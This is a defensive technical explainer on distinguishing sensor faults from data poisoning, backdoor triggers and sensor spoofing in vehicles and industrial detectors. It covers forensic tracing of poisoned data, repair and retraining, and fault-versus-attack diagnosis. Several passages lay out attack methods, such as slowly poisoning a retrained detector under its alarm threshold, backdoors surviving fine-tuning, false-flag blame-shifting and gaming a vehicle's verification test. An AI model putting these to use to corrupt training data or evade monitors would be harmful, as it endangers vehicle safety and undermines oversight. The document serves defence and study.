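A mechanic can test the fault theory by moving the camera to another car. If the defect moves with it, the camera is faulty, but if the defect stays with vehicle 7, the fault is more likely to be in the mount, wiring or computer. The theory would be wrong if the original files in the car's storage were sound and only the uploaded copies had the defect. That would mean someone or something changed the files after recording, and the developer should check who used the upload account from 3 March onwards.

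**Version B.** The 400 frames come from 15 vehicles, but they all passed through one labelling batch. All are labelled "cyclist" and contain the same small yellow square. Fifteen cameras are unlikely to develop the same mark, so a sensor fault is a poor explanation. The evidence fits a backdoor planted during labelling, but an innocent process could also have produced it.

The developer should first find out how the batch was put together. If it contained only cyclists, the flagged frames' shared class adds no evidence. The developer should also find out why five of the 20 vehicles supplied no flagged frames. If each flagged frame were equally likely to come from any of the 20, the chance that a particular vehicle supplied none would be 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 800 million. Those five vehicles probably contributed nothing to the batch, and the developer can check this in the provenance records.

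Next, the developer can paste the square onto a few hundred clean images of other objects and test two models, one trained with the 400 frames and one without. If only the model trained with them detects cyclists in these images, the square works as a trigger, but it may still be accidental. The labelling software could have added it to mark finished cyclists, or it could be a reflector that a delivery company issues to its riders. Either explanation would make poisoning much less likely. The developer can tell them apart by checking the original recordings, where a reflector would appear but a mark added by the software would not.

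Even strong evidence may not justify an accusation if poisoning is rare. Suppose innocent labelling problems of this kind are 200 times as common as poisoned batches, and poisoning is ten times as likely to produce the pattern in version B. The odds are then still 20 to 1 in favour of an innocent cause. The true figures are unknown, but the pattern in version B would justify isolating and investigating the batch long before it justified blaming the annotator.

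### An attack that looks like a drifting sensor

The attack on industrial detectors mentioned earlier is a hard case for the table. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors that learn a plant's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when sensor readings depart from it. Operators regularly retrain these detectors on recent logs. The attacker controls one or more sensors and wants the detector to accept a dangerous false reading later. For example, if the level sensor on a full tank reads low, the tank will keep filling until it overflows.

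Only data that raised no alarm go into retraining, so the attacker has to move in small steps. In a simplified example, the detector tolerates an error of 20 centimetres, and each retraining moves the expected level halfway towards the latest readings. The attacker first reports a level 20 centimetres too low. Retraining lowers the expected level by 10 centimetres, so the next false reading can be 30 centimetres too low. After seven rounds, the expected level has fallen by 70 centimetres, and the detector accepts a reading that is 90 centimetres too low.

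Kravchik and colleagues tested this idea on data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore, using seven attacks that falsified a tank's level. Their simpler method moves each false sequence part of the way towards the planned attack and takes a smaller step if the detector flags it. Using 1 to 39 poisoned sequences, the method got six of the seven attacks past the detector at every sequence length tested, from 2 to 30 readings. The seventh needed only one or two poisoned sequences at the default alarm threshold, but when the threshold was halved, it succeeded only if the detector examined two readings at a time.

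Almost every row of the table would point to a fault here. The error comes from one sensor, grows slowly and has no link to an annotator or a class. The attacker may even have created a real fault, as in a related study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), where an attacker changes a sensor's calibration. A spare sensor may not help either. Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks, because the sensors often share a location, physical protection and a supplier.

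Measuring the tank with a dipstick can show that the sensor is wrong, but not why. The timing and size of the errors may help identify the cause, because ordinary drift would not be expected to advance after each retraining or stay just below the alarm threshold. Operators can also keep the original detector and compare it with each retrained version on recordings of known attacks. If the new version misses an attack that the original caught, they should not install it, whatever caused the change.

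Lower thresholds slow the attack. In the simplified example, a tolerance of 10 centimetres raises the number of retraining rounds it needs from 7 to 16. Examining longer sequences also helped in the experiments. Increasing the length from 2 to 30 readings raised the number of poisoned sequences needed for one attack from 2 to 19, with little loss in ordinary detection. Running two detectors side by side worked even better on artificial signals. It took 8 poisoned sequences to defeat one detector alone and 5 to defeat the other, but 62 to defeat the pair.

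These results come from simulations in which the attacker knew everything about the detector. In many of the tests, the attacker also needed more poisoned data than there was original training data, which would take a long time to feed into a real plant. The experiments show that an attack can imitate drift, but they provide little evidence of how often an attacker would manage it.

### Dirt that works as a trigger

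The opposite mistake is also possible, as with the camera at the bus depot whose stuck pixel became a trigger. Suppose one car has a smear on its lens and spends months on a tram route. Of its 5,000 frames, 4,500 (90 percent) show trams, compared with 1,900 (2 percent) of the 95,000 frames from cars without the smear. A model can reduce its training error by treating the smear as a sign of a tram.

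Models do learn such shortcuts. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models that nobody had poisoned, and attributes them mainly to the composition of the training data. Existing scanners found at most 65 of them. In one model, a patch covering less than 1 percent of the image caused 94 percent of test images to be misclassified as a chosen class. A search program designed that patch, so an ordinary smear might have a much weaker effect. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a related risk from objects that often appear together in public image collections. An attacker can turn one of these objects into a trigger by changing labels, without editing any images.

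By the table's criteria, the smear's presence on a single camera suggests a fault, but its small size and its link to a single class suggest poisoning. The 500 frames without trams are the most useful evidence. If the smear appears in them too, always in the same place and only until someone cleaned the lens, an accident is the better explanation. An attacker would have had reason to keep the smear out of those frames, because including it would weaken the model's association between the smear and trams.

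A lens smeared deliberately on a car assigned to a tram route would produce the same files as one smeared by accident, so the images cannot fully show which happened. This fits the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that triggers cannot be told from natural features without further assumptions. Only outside evidence, such as a record of who had access to the car, could distinguish sabotage from accident. The developer can repair the model without knowing which it was, by adding images of trams filmed through clean lenses and smeared images without trams.

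### Working back from a model's error

Sometimes the investigation starts with a mistake the model made, and the developer wants to know which training examples caused it. An influence estimate measures how much one example contributed. For a training example *z* and a wrong answer from the model,

influence(*z*) = loss without *z* − loss with *z*,

where the loss is low when the model gives the wrong answer confidently. A large positive value means that removing *z* would make the error less likely. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so influence functions approximate the result from the model's derivatives.

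They work poorly for backdoors. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested them on a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images flagged) both stayed below 69 percent. On the larger ImageNet collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. The main difficulty is that poisoned images act together. If 5,000 images carry the trigger, removing one hardly changes the model's answer because the other 4,999 remain.

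Shan and colleagues therefore search for groups of examples:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model had to forget it. Examples with similar changes had similar effects on training.
2. Divide the examples into two groups according to these changes.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give every class the same probability for those examples while keeping its answers for the rest.
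4. Test the copy on the input that caused the error. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, set that group aside as innocent.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no group can be set aside.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the model initially gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91 percent (a loss of 0.09). Forgetting a clean group of training data raised that probability to 98 percent (a loss of 0.02), while forgetting the poisoned group lowered it to about 0.1 percent (a loss of 6.91), so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

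The method found 98.9 percent of the poisoned images in that test, and 99.5 percent of the images it flagged were poisoned. Ten percent of the 50,000 training images were poisoned, so it flagged about 4,970 images, including about 25 clean ones. The search took 11 minutes. The method also worked on photographs of people wearing real glasses as the trigger, where an adapted version of Neural Cleanse found nothing. Across all attacks in the main tests, precision was at least 98.4 percent and recall at least 96.8 percent.

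Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method and report that the best countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4 percent. But one of their tables shows a larger loss, with precision falling from 99.8 to 94.1 percent when the attacker added 10,000 images to blur the boundary between the groups. Adding those images weakened the attack even more than the search, reducing the attack's success rate to 21 percent.

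The method needs the complete training data, the model and the exact input that caused the error. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls at most half the data. They tested the method on classifiers that give each example one label, so applying it to a driving detector would first require defining the error for one box in a crowded scene. In version B, the developer could make a suitable input by pasting the yellow square onto a clean picture of a van.

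The method can also help rule out poisoning. If neither group can be set aside in the first round, Shan and colleagues treat the error as having another cause. This rule correctly ruled out poisoning for every ordinary mistake and evasion attack they tried. They did not test faulty sensors, and an accidental trigger would probably be mistaken for poisoning, because making the model forget the tram frames with the smear would remove the error just as forgetting planted frames would. The method can therefore be used to find the data responsible for an error, but not to determine whether anyone meant to cause harm.

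An attacker may also try to shift the blame to someone else. Shan and colleagues warn of such "false flag" attacks and call for reliable provenance records and human confirmation before anyone acts on a tracing result. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) similarly shows that when several participants train a model together, one of them could manipulate the estimates of each one's contribution without reducing the model's accuracy.

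Other results depend heavily on the tracing method. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5 percent of 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a language model. Methods based only on gradients, which measure how each example changes the model's weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that used both gradients and the model's internal representations found nearly all the poisoned examples.

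In a fleet that uses federated learning, the developer has no central dataset to search for bad data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to identify the participants responsible for an attack. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), such methods typically assume that someone stored gradient information during training. A fleet operator who wants to trace an attack to particular vehicles therefore has to start keeping those records before the attack.

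A company that bought its model can do even less. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which the model's maker traces bad behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence. The company using the model can reach only medium confidence from its logs, and a regulator who sees only the outputs can reach only low confidence. They treat the results of such tracing methods as indicators of a cause, not proof, even when the maker uses them.

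### Repairing faulty recordings

After recalibrating or replacing a faulty sensor, the engineer has to find out when the fault began. If the fault has been present ever since it started, the engineer can list the recordings made since the last good calibration in order and inspect the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the start, and so on. Ten inspections are enough for about 1,000 recordings. This doesn't work for a loose connector, because a good recording may come after a bad one.

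What happens to the old recordings depends on whether the fault destroyed information.

| Fault | Can the true value be recovered? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Known offset *b* or scale error *k* | Yes, from *x* = *y* − *b* or *x* = *y*/*k* | Correct the readings |
| Sensor that moved once in its mount | Usually | Calculate a new calibration for the affected period |
| Constant delay | Yes, if another sensor shows its size | Shift the timestamps |
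| Dirt or dead pixels | No, but the rest of the image is sound | Mask the affected area |
| Noise | Partly | Filter it, or keep it if deployed sensors have similar noise |
| Stuck or missing values | No | Discard that sensor's data for the period |

Labels may need the same correction. If annotators drew 3D boxes around points from a tilted LiDAR, correcting only the points leaves every box in the wrong place. The engineer should test any correction on recordings that weren't used to calculate it, for example by checking whether lamp posts line up in the camera and LiDAR data.

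Masking is meant to make the model ignore part of the input, but the mask can itself become a trigger. If the developer covers the smear on the tram car's images with a black rectangle, the model may learn that black rectangles mean trams. Adding the same rectangle to random images of other classes breaks the connection.

Some faulty data are worth keeping. Cars in use will have dirty lenses, and a model trained only on perfect images may perform poorly when the lens is dirty. The developer should keep frames with such defects if the labels are still correct, the defect appears across many classes and the object is still visible to the sensor. If the label says "cyclist" but mud covers the cyclist completely, the frame trains the camera model to report objects that are not visible in the image.

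### Removing poison and retraining

After poisoning, the developer should quarantine everything from the same source, not just the flagged examples. In version B, that means the whole labelling batch and everything else handled by the same people and accounts. The developer should keep the quarantined data as evidence but not train on it.

If the images in version B match signed originals from the cars, and the yellow square is absent from those originals, the developer can restore the images and have another team label them. If the square was a real object in the street, new labels won't remove it, so the developer would have to leave those frames out or add training examples that show the square with many other classes.

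Retraining should start from a trusted snapshot, a version of both the data and the model from before the source's first contribution. Retraining the latest model on the old data could preserve the backdoor. The developer also has to find anything the poisoned model helped produce, such as labels it drafted for later recordings, because that material is suspect too.

The developer should then test the new model on ordinary images and on images with the suspected trigger. If none of 300 randomly chosen images with the trigger causes the error, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the attack success rate is below about 1 percent on images of that kind. This test does not cover other triggers. If some errors remain, the developer should run the same test on a model trained without the suspect source, because a pattern that covers much of a cyclist could cause errors in any model.

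### Why fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning the existing model on clean data takes less computation than retraining it, but the backdoor may survive, as it did in Liao and colleagues' lane detectors. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. Vassilev and colleagues also cite backdoors that attackers designed to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers.

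*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested several repairs on a backdoored model that retrieves documents for a search system. Before repair, the system scored 54.0 on ordinary questions and 25.6 when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples left a large gap between the two scores, even after pruning 30 percent of the model's weights. Another repair planted a second backdoor and then removed it, in the hope of removing the attacker's as well, but the attacker's backdoor remained.

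A low attack success rate after fine-tuning can also be misleading. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that traces of a backdoor can remain in a model that seems clean. An attacker could reactivate the backdoor using only queries to the model, and further training for a new task could give the attacker another chance to do so. Fine-tuning may also harm ordinary performance. Developers often have only a small trusted dataset, and *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) attributes the loss of accuracy to that dataset not covering everything in the original training set.

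Fine-tuning is more likely to work if the developer knows the trigger and can include it in correctly labelled images, for example by labelling pictures of vans with a yellow square as "van". The model then makes errors on these images that training can correct. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that retraining models against the triggers found in the study removed the weaknesses and reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent. Retraining from a trusted snapshot is safer if the trigger is unknown or the developer has reconstructed it only roughly.

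## Telling a sensor fault from an attack during operation

A developer can take weeks to trace bad training data to its cause, but a moving vehicle has to respond to bad operating data within seconds. The readings often show whether an error is temporary, but they seldom show whether a lasting error is deliberate. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of how software-controlled machines withstand failures, describes an attack in which sound at the right frequency makes parts of a drone's gyroscope resonate, so that the gyroscope reports a false rate of rotation. A loose motor vibrating at that frequency could give the drone's software the same readings.

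### Counting disagreements between sensors

*Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to ignore temporary errors without ignoring lasting ones. The vehicle needs at least two sensors that measure the same quantity, such as speed. Each sensor *i* has an error bound *εᵢ* and a limit *eᵢ* on how many of its last *w* readings may fall outside that bound. A sensor that stays within its limit has at most a transient fault.

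Nobody knows the vehicle's true speed at each moment, so the software compares the sensors with each other. If two readings *yᵢ* and *yⱼ* satisfy

|*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*| > *εᵢ* + *εⱼ*,

the true speed cannot lie within both error bounds, and at least one reading is faulty. A single disagreement means little because every sensor may have some faulty readings. But if both sensors are within their limits, they can have at most *eᵢ* + *eⱼ* faulty readings between them in one window. A larger number of disagreements proves that at least one sensor has exceeded its limit, and the software raises an alarm.

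Park and colleagues tested this on the LandShark, an electric ground robot that determines its speed from a satellite receiver and from encoders, which measure how fast the left and right wheels turn. The table gives their values for a window of 50 readings, or five seconds at ten readings a second.

| Sensor | Error bound | Faulty readings allowed in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 0.19 m/s | 9 |
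| Left wheel encoder | 0.195 m/s | 11 |
| Right wheel encoder | 0.199 m/s | 11 |

The bounds for the satellite receiver and the left encoder add up to 0.385 m/s, and their limits add up to 20 readings, so an alarm requires a disagreement of more than 0.385 m/s in more than 20 of the 50 readings. If the robot drives at 1 m/s and the left wheel slips on snow for a second, during which its encoder reports 1.5 m/s, there are ten disagreements and no alarm. If the encoder keeps reporting 1.5 m/s, the alarm comes at the 21st disagreement, after 2.1 seconds. A car at 20 m/s would travel 42 metres in that time.

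To choose the values, the researchers drove the robot in straight lines at a constant 1 m/s for four minutes over grass, asphalt and snow. For each possible error bound, they found the largest number of readings that fell outside it in any one window. As the bound shrinks, this number rises slowly while the bound excludes only occasional large errors, then steeply once it excludes ordinary noise. They chose the values at the point where the steep rise began.

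Limits on faulty readings that work in one environment may not suit another. If a car's satellite receiver reported wrong speeds for half a minute in a tunnel, it would produce 300 faulty readings in a row. With a window of 50 readings, a limit that tolerated this would have to allow all 50 to be faulty, so the comparison could never raise an alarm. The car would need a much longer window, which would delay detection of real problems.

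An alarm from one pair of sensors doesn't show which of them is wrong. To identify the bad sensor, the software has to assume a maximum number of bad sensors. If at most one of the LandShark's three sensors can be bad, the bad one must be the one that disagrees too often with both of the others. This assumption fails if both wheels spin on ice for several seconds. The encoders then agree with each other, and the software identifies the satellite receiver as the bad sensor even though it is the only one giving the correct speed.

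### Results on the robot

Park and colleagues recorded 17 test runs of about 50 seconds each and added three kinds of attack to the recordings, each on one sensor. One attack added a constant 0.8 m/s to every reading, and another added a random amount between 0 and 0.8 m/s. In the third, the attacker could see the other sensors' readings and chose false values that made the robot's combined speed estimate as uncertain as possible. The software ran a test after every reading, and the table shows the percentage that raised an alarm. The older method has no window and treats any clearly wrong reading as an attack, so it needs wider error bounds.

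| | Older method | Window of 10 | Window of 50 | Window of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 62.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Random error | 4.9 | 36.1 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Attacker who sees the other readings | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No attack (false alarms) | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

A short calculation explains the 93.3 percent. Ignoring the sensors' ordinary noise, a random amount between 0 and 0.8 m/s exceeds 0.385 about 52 percent of the time, or in 26 of 50 readings on average. The chance that it does so in more than 20 of them is about 94 percent. If the attacker reduced the maximum to 0.6 m/s, that chance would fall to about 22 percent. A constant error of 0.3 m/s would go unnoticed except when noise pushed the difference above 0.385. The good results therefore depend on large attacks like this one, whose maximum is 80 percent of the robot's speed.

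The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test runs lasted only about 14 minutes in total. A detector that averaged 13 false alarms an hour would still have a 5 percent chance of raising none in that time. The method has a mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but only if no healthy sensor ever exceeds the limits chosen for it.

An attacker who sees the other readings is a realistic threat, because a vehicle's sensors often share one internal network. Someone with access to it can keep the false values just close enough to the others to avoid too many disagreements. More sensors make this harder. Park, Ivanov and colleagues simulated 200 systems, each with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, a 2017 extension of the work. Some versions of the detector caught some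 of these attacks.

The 2017 paper also describes how to limit the damage from an attack that stays within the fault limits. At each moment, the software calculates the smallest range that contains every speed within the error bounds of at least two of the robot's three sensors. This range can miss the true speed if two sensors are wrong at once, which the limits allow at most 15 times in a window of 50. The software therefore takes the last 50 ranges, widens each to allow for changes in speed since then, and finds the smallest range that contains every speed included in at least 35 of them. This final range always contains the true speed if the sensors stay within their fault limits and the assumed changes in speed are right. On the robot, it was wider than the range for a single moment, averaging 0.40 to 0.54 m/s compared with 0.39 m/s.

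Neither version of the method distinguishes a permanent fault from an attack. Park and colleagues define any sensor that exceeds its limit as "attacked", so a damaged encoder and a hacked one set off the same alarm. Residual tests like those described earlier have the same limitation, because a residual measures the size of an error but not its origin.

### Evidence from the vehicle's movement

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, worked out when physical measurements can distinguish a fault from an attack. They considered attacks on actuators, which are parts such as motors and brakes that carry out commands. An attacker who falsifies the commands can push the machine only in the ways those actuators can, while a physical fault, such as a leak or a broken part, may push it in other ways.

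Their software predicts how the machine should move and estimates the unexplained push *η* that accounts for the difference. It then calculates

*M* = (distance from *η* to the nearest push an attack could cause) − (distance from *η* to the nearest push a fault could cause).

A positive *M* indicates a fault and a negative one an attack. If *M* is zero, the measurements cannot separate them.

In their simulated system, attacks push along the direction (3, 2) and faults along (2, 5). The table works out *M* for three examples.

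| Unexplained push | Distance from attack direction | Distance from fault direction | *M* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 | Fault |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| (3, 4) | 1.66 | 1.30 | 0.36 | Fault |

An attack and a fault could both be causing the push in the last row, but the formula would still give only one result. Roy and Dey assume that the two never coincide. In their two simulations, one with a slowly growing fault and one with an attack, *M* had the correct sign once the estimate had settled. For the first 0.2 seconds after the fault began, *M* did not indicate a fault.

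The formula also fails when attacks and faults push in the same direction. If a motor loses a fifth of its power, the drone moves just as it would if an attacker had reduced the motor command by a fifth. Roy and Dey call an attack that exploits such an overlap "fault-mimicking".

The difficulty is more basic for sensors, because Roy and Dey assume that all measurements are trustworthy, which is in doubt when a sensor may be faulty or spoofed. A 20-metre position error looks the same whether it comes from a damaged receiver or a false satellite signal, so there are no separate directions to compare. Their analysis can still help rule out an actuator problem when several independent sensors agree on how the vehicle moved.

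### Evidence from computer logs

Another approach is to compare copies of the same reading at different points in the computer system. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for electricity networks with many small sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. It compares the measurement in the field, the network message that carried it and the log of the program that received it. It also checks whether the value is unusual given past data from normal operation.

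| What the records contain | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| All three copies agree, but the value is abnormal | Physical fault |
| The network message differs from the field measurement | False data inserted in transit |
| A later value in the program does not follow from the measurement | Attack on the program's memory |

In one case, the field measurement was 1,156,740, while the message and the program log both contained 1,430,308. Someone had changed the value between the device and the program. In another case, all three records contained 1,972,302, which was far outside the normal range, and the cause was a fault.

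The software follows values through the program by drawing a graph of which variables depend on which others, starting from the measurements named in the incident report. It then removes the less important steps, which reduced the graph in the first case from 57 points to 41. An analyst still has to choose the relevant path and draw the final conclusion.

Ahsan and colleagues tested the method on five invented incidents, and it identified the cause correctly in four. In the fifth, a real fault again produced the abnormal value of 1,972,302, but an attacker changed the network message to 1,896,739. Because the copies no longer matched, the method diagnosed an attack. Ahsan and colleagues count this as an error because the fault had caused the failure. It would be fairer to call the diagnosis incomplete, since somebody had also tampered with the network. An investigator who finds evidence of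 an attack should therefore still test the sensor. The study gives no general accuracy rate because there was no suitable collection of incidents for measuring it.

A vehicle could keep similar records, with copies of each reading from the sensor, the internal network and the navigation program. These would help expose an intruder on the network, but not sensor spoofing, because the false signal enters before the first copy is made. If someone transmits false satellite signals, the receiver, the network and the program all record the same wrong position, which counts as a physical fault under the rules in the table.

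For spoofing, where the errors occur may be more informative. A damaged receiver gives wrong positions wherever the car goes, while a roadside transmitter affects every car that passes it and no others. Tall buildings can produce the same pattern by reflecting satellite signals, but the fleet's older recordings would then contain similar errors at that spot. If the errors are new and no building has gone up there recently, interference is more likely. It may still be accidental, for example from badly shielded equipment nearby.

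### Asking a suspect vehicle to take a test

Connected vehicles exchange messages about their position and speed, so they can check each other. *Distinguishing Sensor Faults and Attacks in Connected Vehicle Networks Using Two-Step Verification* (Rathore, Jasti and Griffith, 2023) proposes using a roadside computer to assess the vehicles. The computer first gives each vehicle a reputation based on how well its reports about its neighbours match the neighbours' reports about themselves. Each new reputation is the average of the old one and a score of +1 for a good report or −1 for a bad one. A vehicle that starts at +1 and makes three bad reports falls to 0, then −0.5, then −0.75.

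The computer then sends each suspect vehicle data about trusted vehicles nearby, some of it deliberately altered, and asks whether the data are true. Rathore and colleagues assume that a malicious vehicle will answer correctly because it wants to stay in the network, while a faulty one cannot. The computer therefore classifies a suspect as malicious if all its answers are right and as faulty otherwise. In a simulation with eight vehicles, one suspect got one answer out of three right, so the computer classified it as faulty.

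An attacker who knows this rule can defeat it by giving one wrong answer on purpose. An honest vehicle with an intermittent fault could also be mistaken for an attacker if its sensor happened to recover during the test and it scored perfectly. Setting a task is still valuable because it produces evidence that passive observation can't, but the task would have to be one on which an attacker gains nothing by pretending to be faulty.

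### Is drift gradual and poisoning abrupt?

The NSA, CISA and FBI guidance of May 2025 offers a simpler rule based on the speed of change. Slow, gradual changes in a deployed model's accuracy and performance are "more likely" to come from data drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from an attack. The agencies reason that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and significantly.

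The rule concerns data drift and applies only indirectly to a sensor that drifts. Drift is more likely to be gradual and poisoning more likely to be abrupt, but exceptions occur in both cases, so the speed of a change is a clue to its cause rather than a conclusive test.

Many innocent changes are abrupt. The switch from miles to kilometres, one of the guidance's examples of data drift, happens overnight. If a LiDAR is knocked out of alignment in a car park, its readings change immediately. Roy and Dey point out that faults can develop slowly or rapidly.

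Attacks can also be slow, like the poisoning of industrial detectors described in the previous section. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes similar attacks on moving vehicles, in which small disturbances build up until the vehicle is far off course. A backdoor may not change the figures an operator monitors.

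An attacker who has read the guidance has a reason to act gradually, so the rule will work less well against attackers who have time to plan than against careless ones.

### Why most attack alarms may be false

Machine learning can also combine such clues, as in *Distinguishing Sensor Faults and Malicious Attacks in Connected Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Das, Griffith and Rathore, 2026). But if attacks are rare, most of the attack alarms from even an accurate classifier can be false.

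Suppose, for illustration, that one sensor anomaly in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are faults, and that a classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of each. It would sort a million anomalies as follows.

| | Classified as attack | Classified as fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Faults | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 attack alarms, about 2 percent, are correct. Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare classifiers for this purpose, because a program that called every anomaly a fault would be right 99.9 percent of the time and never find an attack.

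The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the same classifier, the share of correct attack alarms changes as follows.

| Share of anomalies that are attacks | Share of attack alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 16 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 68 percent |

An attack alarm may deserve more belief near a battlefield, where satellite interference is common, than on a quiet country road. No one knows what share of incidents involving cars or drones are caused by attacks overall, partly because operators who find no obvious attack may record an incident as a fault.

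Agreement between independent checks quickly strengthens the evidence for an attack. If a second check is also right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the first one's, a second positive result raises the chance of an attack from 2 to 27 percent. A third positive result from another such check would raise it to 87 percent. Two programs that examine the same speed readings are not independent, because an unusual fault could cause errors in both. A network log and a bench test of the sensor are much closer to independent.

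The rule about abrupt changes gives much weaker evidence than this classifier does. If 90 percent of attacks and 30 percent of faults were abrupt (again, invented figures), an abrupt change would raise the chance of an attack only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 330.

A 2 percent chance of an attack may still justify some action, since it is about 19 times the chance before the alarm and preserving a log takes little effort. It would not justify telling the police that a particular person had attacked the car, or grounding a whole fleet after every such alarm. The operator can match the response to the probability, starting with measures that make sense whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

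### Responding before the cause is known

The vehicle should first get to a safe state, whatever caused the error. A car can slow down, leave more room and stop where it won't be hit. A drone may do better to keep flying on the sensors that still work. Dash and colleagues warn that a drone making an emergency landing could come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands.

The software has to isolate the bad sensors by removing their readings from the calculations that control the vehicle. Some earlier recovery programs isolated every sensor as soon as a detector reported an attack, and steered by a prediction based on earlier data. Dash and colleagues tested one of these programs on a drone with five kinds of sensor, attacking only the satellite receiver and the accelerometer. Without live readings, the program wrongly estimated that the drone was below its target height of 10 metres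 and sent it up to 18 metres. During a second attack, the drone took about 20 seconds longer to land and touched down 15 metres from its destination.

Their own system, DeLorean, isolates only the sensors it finds to be affected:

1. A separate detector reports that something is wrong.
2. DeLorean checks how much the error has grown in each quantity the sensors help to estimate, such as position, speed and angle, and works out which sensors probably caused the pattern.
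3. It removes those sensors from the control calculations.
4. It reconstructs the missing quantities from earlier data and combines them with live readings from the healthy sensors.

A slow attack complicates the last step, because the recent data may already be false when the detector reacts. DeLorean therefore estimates the longest time an attack could have gone unnoticed and uses only data from before that period.

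In tests on four real and two simulated vehicles, DeLorean recovered from 93 percent of attacks on multiple sensors. It correctly identified 96 percent of the affected sensors and wrongly flagged healthy ones in 5 percent of cases. With the second check, false alarms led to about a quarter as many unnecessary recoveries as with other diagnosis methods. Dash and colleagues assumed that the vehicle started in an area free of attacks and had no obstacles in its path, so a car in traffic would need a separate way to avoid collisions.

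DeLorean's steps do not depend on an attacker's intentions, so a similar procedure should also work for many permanent faults, although DeLorean was tested on attacks. But reconstruction is useful only for a short time, because small errors soon add up to a large error in position unless another sensor corrects them.

The software also needs a rule for when to trust an isolated sensor again. The computers on Qantas Flight 72 resumed using live data after 1.2 seconds without checking it, and accepted a second spike. The method of Park and colleagues, by contrast, keeps every excessive disagreement on record for as long as the system runs. This protects better against a returning fault, but an attacker could use a few seconds of false signals to make the vehicle stop using a working sensor for the rest of its journey. A compromise would be to require the sensor to agree with independent sensors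 for a period before it is trusted again, and for longer after each new failure.

### Preserving and quarantining the logs

The vehicle should save the evidence while it recovers. Bulusu lists poor records of events across software and hardware as one of four main gaps in the field. Bulusu also notes that precise, intermittent attacks are hard to distinguish from natural disturbances using statistics alone. Useful records include raw sensor readings, network messages, motor commands, calibration and software versions, and the time and place. The vehicle should store the readings at their full rate, which the recorder on Flight 72 did not do.

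Technicians should copy a device's memory before they switch it off. The faulty unit on Flight 72 worked normally after a restart, and investigators never found the cause. They should store the copy, with a signed hash, where the vehicle's software cannot overwrite it, since an intruder who changed the readings might also be able to change the log.

Investigators may also find from the records that neither a sensor fault nor an attack was responsible. Bulusu describes drones that became unstable because they carried a new load while the control software still used settings for the old one. Every sensor can be accurate, but the drone doesn't move as the software predicts, so the residuals grow. Replacing the sensors or searching for an intruder would not correct those settings.

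Suspect logs should stay out of retraining until someone has established what is wrong with them. The NSA, CISA and FBI guidance advises developers to clean their data before every process that adjusts a model, including fine-tuning. If a fleet uploads interesting events automatically, the vehicle therefore needs to mark suspect recordings before it sends them. Otherwise, a clip of a vehicle braking hard for a phantom obstacle could go straight into the training set.

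The quarantine should include data recorded well before the alarm. If a sensor last passed an independent check on Monday and the alarm came on Thursday, all its recordings since Monday are suspect, because a slow drift or a patient attacker may have been corrupting the data for days. Recordings from the vehicle's other sensors can return to use sooner, once the developer has confirmed that they don't rely on the suspect sensor for their timing, position or labels.
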